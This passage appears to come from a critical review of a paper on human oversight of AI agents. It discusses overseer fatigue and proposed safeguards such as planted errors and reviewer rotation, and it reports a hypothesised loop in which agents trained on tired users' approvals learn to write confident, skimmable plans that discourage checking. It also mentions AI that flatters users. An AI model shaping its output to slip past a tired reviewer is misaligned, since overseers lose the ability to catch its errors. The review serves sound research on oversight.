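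They think agents make this worse. The user has to pursue her own goal, follow a long, fast-moving record of the agent's work, and judge whether each action is safe. As she tires, she approves plans because they read well. If developers then count her approvals as successes and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. Such plans encourage her to check even less, and the next round of training makes the problem worse.

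The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its steps is uneven. In the programming study, people who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So if programmers lost skill by delegating their work, they would probably become worse overseers. But the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it did not follow anyone long enough to measure a loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies did look for a loss of skill, with mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. They support it with related research on AI systems that flatter users, but cite no measurements of the loop itself.

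Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" also goes further than much of the evidence they cite, which concerns people who use AI, for example to write essays, rather than people who check its work. A programmer who carefully reviews an agent's code might learn from it. The effect on her over several years probably depends on whether she reviews the code or just approves it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They are more convincing when they argue that better explanations won't solve the problem. An explanation helps only someone with the time and knowledge to question it, and no interface can remove a manager's demand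 for more output.

The paper proposes six kinds of support. Most come from earlier research on automation and on how people use computers, but the paper does not test any of them on people who oversee agents. The table compares the six with results from other studies.

| Support | Example | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record one's own view before seeing the agent's | Judging first did not help physicians classify heart sounds |
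| Choosing what needs approval | Review related changes together, and automate routine checks | Some programmers took passing checks as proof that the code was correct |
| Monitoring the overseer | Plant known errors and track review times | Planted errors reveal detection rates, and programmers spent longer on defects they fixed |
| Training | Practise regularly without AI | Better programmers fixed more defects, but nobody in that study received training |
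| Managing workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Untested in the trial and the programming study |
| Designing the job | Use a reviewer who does not benefit from approval | Untested in the trial and the programming study |

One new proposal is to track whether an overseer asks for more information as the stakes rise. Another is to track whether an agent's style changes as the overseer gets tired, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. Both would require close surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use such data to judge staff performance.

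Planting errors has the best support, but an employer would have to interpret the results carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break or retraining. The programmers in the study missed 61% of the silent defects in a fairly short session, so a company that sent people on a break after every miss would do so constantly. It would need to compare each person's detection rate with their rate when rested. This would take about 80 planted errors before a decline and another 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%.

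Planted errors would not have helped the farm analysts, because neither option was wrong. The agent could instead run all 16 combinations of the four choices. If 15 supported expanding the programme, it would hardly matter which combination the agent picked. If only eight did, the analyst would know that the recommendation depended on choices she still had to make, and could tell the cooperative so. The agent might still leave out a fifth choice that mattered more, so someone who knows the subject should help draw up the list of choices.

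Agents also have an advantage over human assistants because researchers can replay their choices. *Inference after coding agents* makes use of this, and a company could do something similar by running the same agent on the same data a hundred times and counting which options it picked. An analyst can also leave the agent less to decide by specifying exactly what to estimate, though she has to know what she wants to measure before she asks. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent's prior beliefs may influence its analysis less when the user does this.
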